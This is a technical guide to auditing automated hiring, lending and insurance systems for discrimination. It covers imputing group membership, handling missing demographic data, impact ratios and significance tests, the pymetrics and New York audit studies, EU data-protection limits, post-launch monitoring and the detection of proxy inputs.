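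The weighted calculation can still hide a disparity. Suppose two neighbours called Johnson, one Black and one white, each have a 50 per cent estimated probability of being Black. If a lender refuses the Black neighbour and approves the white one, the calculation assigns half of each decision to each group and shows no disparity. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) measured this error in North Carolina. The gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted method estimated it at 24.1.

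McCartan and colleagues' own method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5. It compares people who live in the same area but have different surnames. If residents whose surnames are common among Black people get fewer loans than their neighbours, BIRDiE attributes the difference to race. This assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area, which is reasonable for a credit model that never receives names. It is much less reasonable when recruiters read the names or when the racial categories are broad. For example, McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian person called Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian people.

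A small survey can make imputation much more useful. If the auditor asks a random sample of people with each label what group they belong to, and finds the error rates of 5 and 30 per cent, they can solve the two equations above to recover the 60 and 40 per cent. They can also use the survey to test the equations' assumption that the employer selected mislabelled members of a group as often as correctly labelled ones.

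### When people do not answer

Missing answers can conceal a disparity even when every recorded answer is correct. Suppose an employer selects 300 of the 500 applicants who say they belong to the first group and 100 of the 200 who say they belong to the second. The selection rates are 60 and 50 per cent, and the ratio is 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. But another 100 members of the second group left the form blank, and the employer selected 20 of them. The true rate for the second group is 120 out of 300, or 40 per cent, and the true ratio is 0.67.

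The auditor would not know which group those 100 people belong to, but would know that only 20 per cent of them succeeded, far below the rate for either group. That is already a reason to investigate. The auditor can also calculate the most extreme possibilities:

- If the 80 rejected people all belong to the second group and the 20 selected people to the first, the rates are 320/520 and 100/280, and the second group's rate is 0.58 of the first's.
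- If it is the other way round, the rates are 300/580 and 120/220, and the second group's rate is 1.05 times the first's.

These bounds hold regardless of why people left the form blank. They are too wide to show whether the ratio is above 0.8, so the auditor should report that the result is inconclusive and try to narrow the bounds, for example by surveying some of the 100 nonrespondents or imputing their group.

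### The published New York audits

Missing answers are common in practice. In *Auditing the Audits*, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every bias audit they could find under Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

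Race or sex data were missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several audits far more applicants lacked these data than had them. The researchers could not identify the job in 62 per cent of the audits or the date the employer first used the tool in 86 per cent.

The source of the data was often unclear as well. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16 per cent used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. Because the law lets audits pool records from several employers and different jobs, readers usually could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain some of the same results.

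The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. At least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit could have revealed anything about how the tool treats real applicants.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier student investigation, in which 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain many ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and this often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

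The researchers then calculated how far missing data could change the results. If an employer selected s of a group's n known applicants and x applicants did not state their group, the group's selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). They divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group. For the second group in the example above, this gives a range of 0.56 to 1.11. An internal auditor can narrow the range slightly, to between 0.58 and 1.05, because the employer knows how many of the applicants who did not state their group it selected, a number the law does not require it to publish.

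The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the impact ratios. The true share may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group and that the employer rejected every one of them, which the researchers agree is unlikely. When they spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. They preferred the wider bounds because people who leave the form blank probably differ from those who fill it in. Even 28 per cent is high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 should not reassure anyone who does not know how many answers were missing. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' data were missing.

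Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish bounds and report selection rates for the people who did not answer. An internal auditor can do both with a few lines of code.

### Sensitive data under EU law

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data. The list in *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an auditor can test for sex or age discrimination under the ordinary data protection rules.

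The AI Act originally let only the developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit model can now test it for bias using data on ethnicity. The regulation does not require these newly included organisations to run such tests.

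The processing must be exceptional and "strictly necessary" to detect or correct a bias that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for the necessity condition to stay strict, National Law Review reported. The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record why. An auditor can use synthetic applicants to test whether a model reacts to a foreign-sounding name, but not to find out how many real applicants from each ethnic group it refused. An auditor who needs to detect a 6-point gap, and can do so with 1,000 survey replies, would struggle to justify collecting the ethnicity of 200,000 customers. Imputed ethnicity probably needs the same justification, since it is also information about an identifiable person's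 origin.

The organisation must also limit reuse of the data, pseudonymise them (replace names with codes), control and document who has access, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. No other party may receive or access the data. On a plain reading, a bank could not send its customers' ethnicity to the vendor of its model, or even to an outside auditor. The vendor would have to supply the scores, and the bank's own staff would match them to the sensitive data.

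### Keeping audit data apart from production

These conditions are good practice for any organisation, including those outside the EU. If the people and models that make decisions have no access to data on race, it is much harder to accuse the organisation of using it.

The production team exports each case's score, decision and inputs under a random code. A separate store holds the protected characteristics under the same codes, whether people stated them or the auditor imputed them. Someone outside both teams keeps the table that links codes to names. The auditor joins the two files inside the store and takes out only totals, such as "312 of 540 selected". Very small totals should stay in the store, because a count of one or two may identify the people counted.

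The auditor should then try to break the separation. An attempt to open the store from a model developer's account should produce an error, and a search of the training tables and production code should find no column copied from the store. Imputed probabilities need particular attention because a developer could easily recreate them from names and addresses the organisation already holds, then use them as a model input without opening the store.

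Deleting individual records can conflict with the need to prove later what the audit found. The auditor can delete these records on the date set at the start and keep the group totals, the code, the error rates and the written reasons for using sensitive data. Nobody could then rerun the analysis on the same people, so a second analyst should check the results before that date.

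## Measuring differences in outcomes between groups

Once the auditor knows or has estimated who belongs to which group, they first calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The EEOC's question-and-answer document *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60 per cent) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/60, or 0.5.

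Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a disparity that an employer may have to justify. They adopted the rule in 1978 as a practical way to pick out serious differences, not as a legal definition of discrimination.

The EEOC now intends to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to finalize the withdrawal in November, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines, and New York City's law on hiring tools separately requires the calculation of impact ratios.

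### Size and statistical significance

An impact ratio does not show whether a difference could be due to chance. The usual check is the two-sample z-test:

p̂ = (x₁ + x₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

For each group, n is the number of applicants, x is the number selected and s is the selection rate. The selection rate for both groups combined is p̂. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

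Suppose 240 of 400 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants pass the screening for a job. The rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.67. The combined rate p̂ is 280/500, or 0.56, and the bottom line of the formula comes to 0.0555. Dividing the 0.20 difference by 0.0555 gives z = 3.6, so chance is a poor explanation. (The employer has data on every applicant, so nobody doubts that the rates differed in the past. The test helps to show whether the same process would probably produce a gap again.)

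A large difference can be unreliable. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but z is only 0.5. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agency would not treat these figures alone as adverse impact, although it might if Black applicants' lower rate persisted.

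A statistically significant difference can also be trivial. If a lender approves 50.5 per cent of 100,000 men and 50 per cent of 100,000 women, z is 2.2, but the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.99. Many auditors therefore require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 before they report adverse impact.

That double requirement can be too lenient on small employers. An auditor needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent. An employer with 60 applicants could have a serious problem and still get a statistically insignificant result. For this reason, the agencies chose a rule of thumb over a significance test as their main measure.

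A range of plausible ratios is more informative than a pass or a fail. The auditor can calculate an approximate 95 per cent range by dividing and multiplying the impact ratio by exp(1.96 × √[(1 − s₁)/x₁ + (1 − s₂)/x₂]). For the job with 500 applicants, the range is 0.52 to 0.86. This range includes 0.8 even though z is 3.6, because the z-test checks whether the ratio differs from 1. The auditor can be confident that Black applicants are less likely to pass, but not quite as confident that the true ratio is below four-fifths. For the job with 3 Black hires, the range is 0.24 to 2.3, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

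### Small groups and many tests

If a group is too small, the auditor can add data from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. The EEOC's regulations (2024) allow both. Either works only if the model, the cut-off and the kind of applicant are roughly the same across the combined data.

The auditor can also choose a test to suit the sample size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a large-sample test like the one above only when each group has at least 30 people selected and at least 30 rejected. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely and updates on the recorded outcomes. The test then draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates and counts how often one group's rate is lower. For the employer with 3 Black hires, this method gives a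 probability of only about 64 per cent that Black applicants really have the lower rate.

Some groups are too small for any statistical test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the difference is significant. If it rejects 90 per cent of applicants, a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. For smaller groups, the auditor can read the individual files and report that the statistics are inconclusive.

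Audits of large employers can produce false alarms because they test many jobs. If none of 100 jobs has a real disparity, an auditor who tests each at the 0.05 level should expect about five significant differences by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits these false alarms. The auditor converts each job's z-statistic into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups had equal chances, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the limit for the kth smallest is 0.05 × k/m. The auditor flags the job with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every job ranked before it.

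For example, five jobs might have p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three jobs. Without the correction, the auditor would also flag the fourth. The auditor should keep both the corrected and uncorrected results, because a regulator or plaintiff interested only in the fourth job has no reason to correct for the other four.

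### Why each job needs its own test

Combining results from different jobs can hide a disparity completely. Suppose the employer in the first example is also filling a second job, for which 80 of 100 white applicants and 240 of 300 Black applicants pass.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
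| Job 2 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Both jobs | 320 of 500 (64%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.0 |

Black applicants have the highest selection rate in the pooled figures because three-quarters of them applied for job 2, which was easier to get, while most white applicants applied for job 1. The pooled figures are correct, but the high pass rate for job 2 does not help anyone who applied for job 1.

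Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any of them. If one job accepts 20 per cent of applicants from every group and another accepts 60 per cent, a group that applies mainly for the first will have a lower pooled acceptance rate than a group that applies mainly for the second. An employer that reports only pooled figures could therefore wrongly appear to discriminate.

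If each job has few applicants, the auditor can combine the evidence across jobs without pooling the rates. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares the number of Black applicants who passed each job's screening with the number who would have passed at that job's overall rate. In job 1, the overall rate is 56 per cent, so 56 of the 100 Black applicants would have passed, 16 more than did. Job 2 has no shortfall. The total shortfall of 16 is 2.8 times its standard error, so the disparity remains statistically significant. But a shortfall in one job can cancel out a surplus in another, so the auditor should also look at the jobs separately.

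### The pymetrics outcome study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, showed how much pooling can hide in practice. The researchers obtained records from the hiring vendor pymetrics, whose models compare how applicants and a client's current employees play online games. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

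In the pooled results, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. Each group's rate was more than 0.8 times the white rate, and pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own pooled analysis.

The researchers then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

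| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

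Fewer than 1 per cent of positions showed adverse impact for Hispanic and white applicants. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6 per cent. These are percentages of the positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), however, describes 10.62 per cent as a share of the jobs in the dataset. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

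The affected positions received a disproportionate share of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because a test is more likely to find a disparity in a position with many applicants. If a position had 30 Black applicants and a great many white applicants, and 58 per cent of the white applicants passed, the ratio of Black to white pass rates would have to fall to about 0.7 before the difference was significant, even without the correction.

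Grouping positions by occupation was enough to hide most of the disparities. For example, the combined ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. She said this was roughly the pattern they found.

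The study's main weakness is missing data, since about 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they could not test positions with too few answers and did not count affected applicants who left the question blank. This is good reason to think the reported number of people affected is too low. But the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who answer fare differently from people who don't.

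Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, so US employment law may not cover every position. The researchers could not see whom the employers hired, and they have no evidence of what caused the disparities.

The results are still a reason not to rely on tests before launch. The company required each model to pass the four-fifths test among its test players, but a model that passed could evidently still fail among applicants for a particular job.

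Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, instead of combining data across jobs and employers as New York City allows. An employer that buys a hiring tool should therefore ask the vendor for results on its own vacancies, or calculate them itself.

The study also found that, of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. An employer cannot detect such repeated rejection in its own records, but it can ask the vendor whether other employers use the same model.

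### Refusals, scores and prices

Comparing selection rates can make a difference in rejection rates look small. In another of the EEOC's examples, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record disqualifies 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of white people. The impact ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, but the rule is two and a half times as likely to exclude a Hispanic applicant as a white one. The agencies would consider this adverse impact because the difference is practically important and the figures come from a large national sample.

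The denial odds ratio makes a difference in refusal rates easier to see. A group's odds of refusal are the number refused divided by the number accepted. If one group has 10 refused and 90 accepted, and another has 4 refused and 96 accepted, the ratio is (10/90)/(4/96), or about 2.7. According to Alston & Bird (2024), New York State's insurance regulator suggests this measure to insurers, along with impact ratios and standardised mean differences.

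When a hiring tool produces a score but no decision, auditors following New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains. This comparison is a poor guide if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. If the top 200 are 150 men and 50 women, the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0, but the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The auditor should use the real cut-off wherever there is one.

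For prices, the auditor can compare averages. If the average insurance premium is $640 for women and $600 for men, and premiums have a standard deviation of $200, the standardised mean difference is 40/200, or 0.2. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference is about 4.5 times its standard error. But a $40 average difference could mean that every woman pays $40 more or that one woman in ten pays $400 more, so the auditor should also compare the highest prices.

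A difference in prices or refusals may partly reflect factors that the law allows a company to consider. Mondaq's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Proposed Artificial Intelligence Circular* describes an earlier draft of the New York insurance letter, which also listed marginal effects. Here, a marginal effect is the difference between groups' chances of refusal that remains after a statistical model adjusts for chosen factors, such as past claims. The auditor should report the difference both before and after adjustment, because some of the factors may be proxies, as in the British car insurance study.

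### Error rates and conflicts between measures

A lender may object that its selection rates differ because one group is more likely to default. The auditor can respond by comparing people from each group who have the same outcome. The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among people who would default. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a study of applicant-tracking software, calls the difference between two groups' true positive rates the "equal opportunity difference".

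Both rates require outcomes for rejected people too, and Bana advises employers to get those outcomes by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage.

Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 400 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the lender approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. It approves 560 people in A and 440 in B, an impact ratio of 0.79. The error rates are identical, so on that measure the lender treats the groups equally. But the groups differ in the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 86 per cent in A and 73 per cent in B.

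The lender could equalise the selection rates by approving another 120 people in B. Only 80 of the people in B still without a loan would repay one, so at least 40 of the new borrowers would default. The error rates would then differ. When the groups' repayment rates differ, no useful lending rule can equalise the selection rates, the error rates and the repayment rates of approved borrowers at the same time. An auditor who reports only one of these measures has in effect chosen which kind of equality to check.

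| Measure | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | How do the groups' chances of selection compare? | Does not consider whether applicants were equally qualified |
| Denial odds ratio | How do their odds of refusal compare? | Can look dramatic when refusals are rare |
| Standardised mean difference | How far apart are their average scores or prices? | Can hide a difference near the cut-off |
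| True and false positive rates | Do people with the same outcome get the same decision? | Needs outcomes for rejected people |
| Equal-score test | Do people with the same score have the same outcome? | Does not compare the groups' chances of selection |

An auditor assessing a disparate-impact claim should start with the measure closest to the decision, usually selection rates or prices. Error rates can then help explain the disparity, provided the recorded outcomes are unbiased.

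### Black women and other combined groups

A system can pass separate tests for race and sex and still disadvantage Black women. Suppose an employer selects 180 of 300 white men, 180 of 300 white women, 62 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. The selection rate for Black applicants is 0.85 of the rate for white applicants, and the rate for women is 0.91 of the rate for men. But the rate for Black women is 0.65 of the rate for Black men (z = 3.1).

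The EEOC's guidance does not require employers to compare such subgroups, because the agency considers a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The example shows that this is not safe to assume. The agency also says that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. New York City's audits include combinations of race and sex.

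The group selected most often may not be the one an auditor expects. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents on fictional candidates whose names suggested different races and sexes. Only one of 34 impact ratios was below 0.8. It came from a hiring task in which a Claude Sonnet model selected 50 per cent of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6 per cent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. The test used only 24 profiles, so its results are weak evidence about real applicants.

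Two sexes, seven racial groups and five age bands make 70 combinations, many of them with very few people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that the disparities measured for these groups vary in reliability, so ranking groups by the size of their disparity alone will tend to put the smallest groups first. The auditor can begin with combinations that have enough people, correct for the number of tests, and list the untested combinations in the report.

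### Choices to make before seeing the results

An auditor who can choose among three time periods, two ways of grouping jobs and two comparison groups has 12 possible analyses, and at least one may give a convenient answer. The auditor should therefore record the choices, with reasons and a date, before calculating any group's rate.

**The unit of analysis** should normally be a single job at a single employer, or a single loan product. Auditors can reasonably combine two vacancies that have the same duties, model and cut-off, but they should not combine them because one has an awkward result.

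**The stage at which an audit measures outcomes** matters because a later stage can offset a disparity from an earlier one. If a model passes 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and recruiters then hire 20 per cent of the remaining men and 30 per cent of the remaining women, the employer hires 12 per cent of each group. The federal guidelines start with this final result and usually do not expect employers to examine each stage if the final result shows no adverse impact. But Title VII refers to "a particular employment practice", and recruiters never considered the women whom the model rejected. An audit of an AI system should measure both the system's own stage and the final result.

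The auditor must also decide who counts as an applicant at each stage. The EEOC excludes people who withdraw voluntarily, but an employer should not count people as withdrawn if an automatic rule turned them away.

**The time window** should be long enough to give reliable numbers without mixing different versions of the system. If the employer lowered the cut-off in June, figures for the whole year describe neither version. The auditor can start with the 12 months before the audit, for example, and split them wherever the objective record shows an important change.

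The comparison group is usually the one with the highest selection rate, but if that group is tiny, it can distort every ratio. If an employer selects all three members of one group and 70 per cent of each other group, every other group has a ratio of 0.7. New York City allows auditors to leave out very small groups altogether, but an auditor can instead set a minimum size for the comparison group and still report the smaller groups' results.

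### Monitoring after launch

A group's results can worsen after launch because different people apply, staff use the scores differently or the developer updates the model. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that this can happen even when overall performance seems stable. New York's insurance regulator expects insurers to test their systems before launch, at regular intervals afterwards and after any material change.

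Repeating the same significance test every month creates false alarms. If there is no real difference and the months are independent, monthly tests at the 5 per cent level have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result in a year. Most fairness tests check for exact equality in a fixed set of data, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026). With enough cases, such a test will detect a difference too small to matter. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation.

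Checking each month separately can also miss a lasting problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) contrasts a commercial tool from Amazon, which raises an alert when one period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, with a CUSUM monitor, which adds up small excesses over time. The formula for a CUSUM is:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k)

Here gₜ is the gap between two groups' selection rates in month t, and k is the tolerated gap. The monitor raises an alarm when the total C exceeds a chosen level.

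Suppose an employer assesses 200 men and 200 women a month and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, but the measured gap is 10 points every month. With selection rates near half, the monthly confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. This overlaps the allowed range, so the monthly check never raises an alert. The CUSUM adds the 5-point excess each month and passes its alarm level of 15 in the fourth month.

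With a lower alarm level, the auditor would find the problem sooner but also get more false alarms. They can choose a level by simulating several years of data with no real gap, then with a serious one, and counting the months before an alarm in each case.

When a developer updates the model, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same cases. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used simulations to test whether such comparisons reliably show that an update has reduced a gap in error rates. Intervals meant to contain the true change 95 per cent of the time did so 92 per cent of the time with one standard method and 85 per cent with another, so an auditor who relied on the second method would be overconfident.

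Ceross and Zhu recommend setting a margin for what counts as an improvement and reporting each group's performance separately. The gap between groups can be misleading on its own. If the true positive rate falls from 80 to 65 per cent for men and from 70 to 60 per cent for women, the gap halves even though the model has become worse for both.

### Why a disparity is not proof of unlawful discrimination

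Showing a disparity is only the first step in a Title VII case, and the employer can still justify the practice that caused it. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a 1989 Supreme Court case in which workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white while most other staff were white. The court sent the case back because the workers had to show which hiring practices caused the imbalance. Congress overrode another part of that decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

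The mix of applicants can also produce a low ratio. If an employer runs a campaign to attract women and many who apply lack a required licence, the women's selection rate may fall without any change in how the employer assesses them. The federal guidelines recognise this exception. An auditor can check for this effect by comparing women who came through the campaign with those who applied in the usual way.

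A ratio above 0.8 is not a defence either. The EEOC says the four-fifths rule does not permit up to 20 per cent discrimination, and an employer that deliberately rejects one applicant because of her race breaks the law whatever its ratios are. An employer also cannot protect itself by keeping no figures. Under the federal guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if the employer has fewer members of a group in the job than would be expected from the local labour market.

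## Finding inputs that reveal group membership

If a lender's model never receives applicants' race but still refuses Black applicants more often, some of its inputs may be standing in for race. The auditor checks this in two stages. The first measures proxy capacity, which is how well an input predicts a protected characteristic. The second measures proxy use, which is how much the system's output depends on an input with that capacity.

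In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz and illustrate it with face recognition. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a photograph, so photographs have proxy capacity for race. But a system that compares faces does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage. Capacity is the easier of the two to test, because the auditor needs only the inputs and data on group membership. Developers can test it before they train a model.

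### Three definitions of a proxy

Under the broadest definition, an input is a proxy if it is statistically associated with a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that judges applicants' qualifications by the vocabulary in their letters. They assume that education widens people's vocabulary and tends to weaken religious belief. Vocabulary is then associated with religion, which makes it a proxy.

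Niki Kilbertus and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an input is a proxy only if the protected characteristic causes it, directly or indirectly. In the hiring example, vocabulary is not a proxy for religion under this definition, because education affects both but religion does not affect vocabulary.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz instead call an input a proxy if it predicts the target because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and the target. Suppose women drive more safely than men and are more likely to work part-time. A car insurer's model may then learn that part-time workers make fewer claims, although working part-time doesn't prevent accidents. Part-time work is then a proxy for sex. Vocabulary is again not a proxy for religion, because it predicts qualifications through education.

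Lenders often use a similar definition. The law firm Relman Colfax spent three years testing Upstart's lending model under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. In the last of its four public reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm treats an input as a "close proxy" if its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. It also notes that US agencies and courts have never clearly defined the term.

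One of Upstart's inputs, the year of an applicant's most recent degree, shows how much the definition matters. It belonged to a group of inputs that helped predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, so it is a proxy for age under the statistical definition. It is also a proxy under the causal definition, since people born earlier usually graduate earlier. But Relman Colfax concluded that these inputs were not solely proxies for being 62 or older. It trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, each time with and without these inputs. If the inputs had worked only by separating the two age groups, removing them would have made no difference within either group. Removing them made the model slightly but significantly worse in at least one group.

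The result is weaker than it may seem. The younger group included everyone under 62, so graduation year could still have improved predictions by separating borrowers of 25 from borrowers of 60. Repeating the test within ten-year age bands would be stricter. (Even a pure proxy for age might be lawful in US lending, because lenders may consider age in favour of older applicants.)

An auditor can use the statistical definition to decide which inputs to examine, because it requires no assumptions about causes. The narrower definitions are more useful for deciding what to do about flagged inputs. Under these definitions, whether an input counts as a proxy also depends on the model. For example, part-time work might be a proxy for sex in a model of insurance claims but a legitimate input in a model of income.

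### Screening the inputs

The simplest screen measures the association between each input and each protected characteristic. Correlation suits numerical inputs whose relationship to the characteristic is roughly linear. Mutual information, which also works for categories, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On the scale Weerts and colleagues use, 0 means the variables are independent and 1 means they are interchangeable.

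They tried it on a public dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US Census. The highest score for sex was only 0.271, for an input describing the person's relationship to the householder. Yet of the 19,716 people whose relationship was "husband", all but one were men. The auditor should therefore check the counts for each value of an input as well as its overall score.

Screening inputs one at a time also misses combinations that reveal group membership. Suppose a school admitted only boys until 1990, and 1,000 applicants attended it, 400 before the change and 600 after. If half of the 600 are women, then 70 per cent of the 1,000 are men. Attending the school is weak evidence of sex, and so is leaving any school before 1990, but an applicant who left this school before 1990 must be a man.

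The auditor can find such combinations by training a model to predict group membership from all the inputs at once. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model as the deployed system, so that it can find the same kinds of relationship. Relman Colfax's monitors did this for Upstart with two simpler types of model. They scored each by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of predicted group members who belong to the group with the share of actual members the model finds.

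| Characteristic | F1 from guessing at random in the groups' proportions | Best F1 using all of Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitors considered the improvement for age substantial, and those for sex and race too small to matter in practice. Their conclusion about sex is debatable, because the inputs closed more than a quarter of the gap between guessing and a perfect score for sex, compared with about half for age and a tenth for race. The result for race may be too low, because the only race labels the monitors had were imputed, and errors in the labels make a group harder to predict.

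The monitors then ranked individual inputs by Information Value, a measure of how differently two groups are spread across an input's values, and examined any input above 0.3. Only inputs that predicted age exceeded this level. Near-duplicate inputs complicate such rankings, because a model may rely on one of them and make the others look harmless. To check for this with race, the monitors merged the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and removed those that revealed the most about race. They had to remove about 200 combinations before predictions of race were no better than guessing, which suggests that information about race was spread thinly across many inputs.

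A high score for all the inputs together does not show which input, if any, the lender could remove. Sharma points out that if creditworthiness differs between groups, the combinations that reveal group membership may be the same ones that predict default. A low score is also inconclusive. Relman Colfax warns that a complex model can combine inputs internally in ways that a simpler screening model does not reveal.

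### Why averages miss small pockets

Correlation and mutual information measure an input's average relationship with group membership across everyone in the data. A single value of that input can reveal the group of a few people almost perfectly while barely affecting the average.

Imagine 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority. Fifty applicants, 48 of them from the minority, have an account at a small credit union founded by a community association. The correlation between having an account there and belonging to the minority is only 0.20, because the other 952 members of the minority don't have one. An auditor who investigated only correlations above 0.5 would miss this input. But a flexible model could learn to give lower scores to these fifty people, nearly all of whom belong to the minority.

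Mutual information can even rank values in the wrong order. In the census data, Sharma found that being from the United States scored higher than being from China as a predictor of whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander. Yet 97.5 per cent of the people from China belonged to that group, compared with 1 per cent of those from the United States. The United States scored higher because 43,832 people were from there and only 122 were from China.

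### A test for the most revealing value

Sharma proposed a "distributional proxy test" that uses an input's most revealing values instead of its average. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods, and has applied for patents covering some of them.

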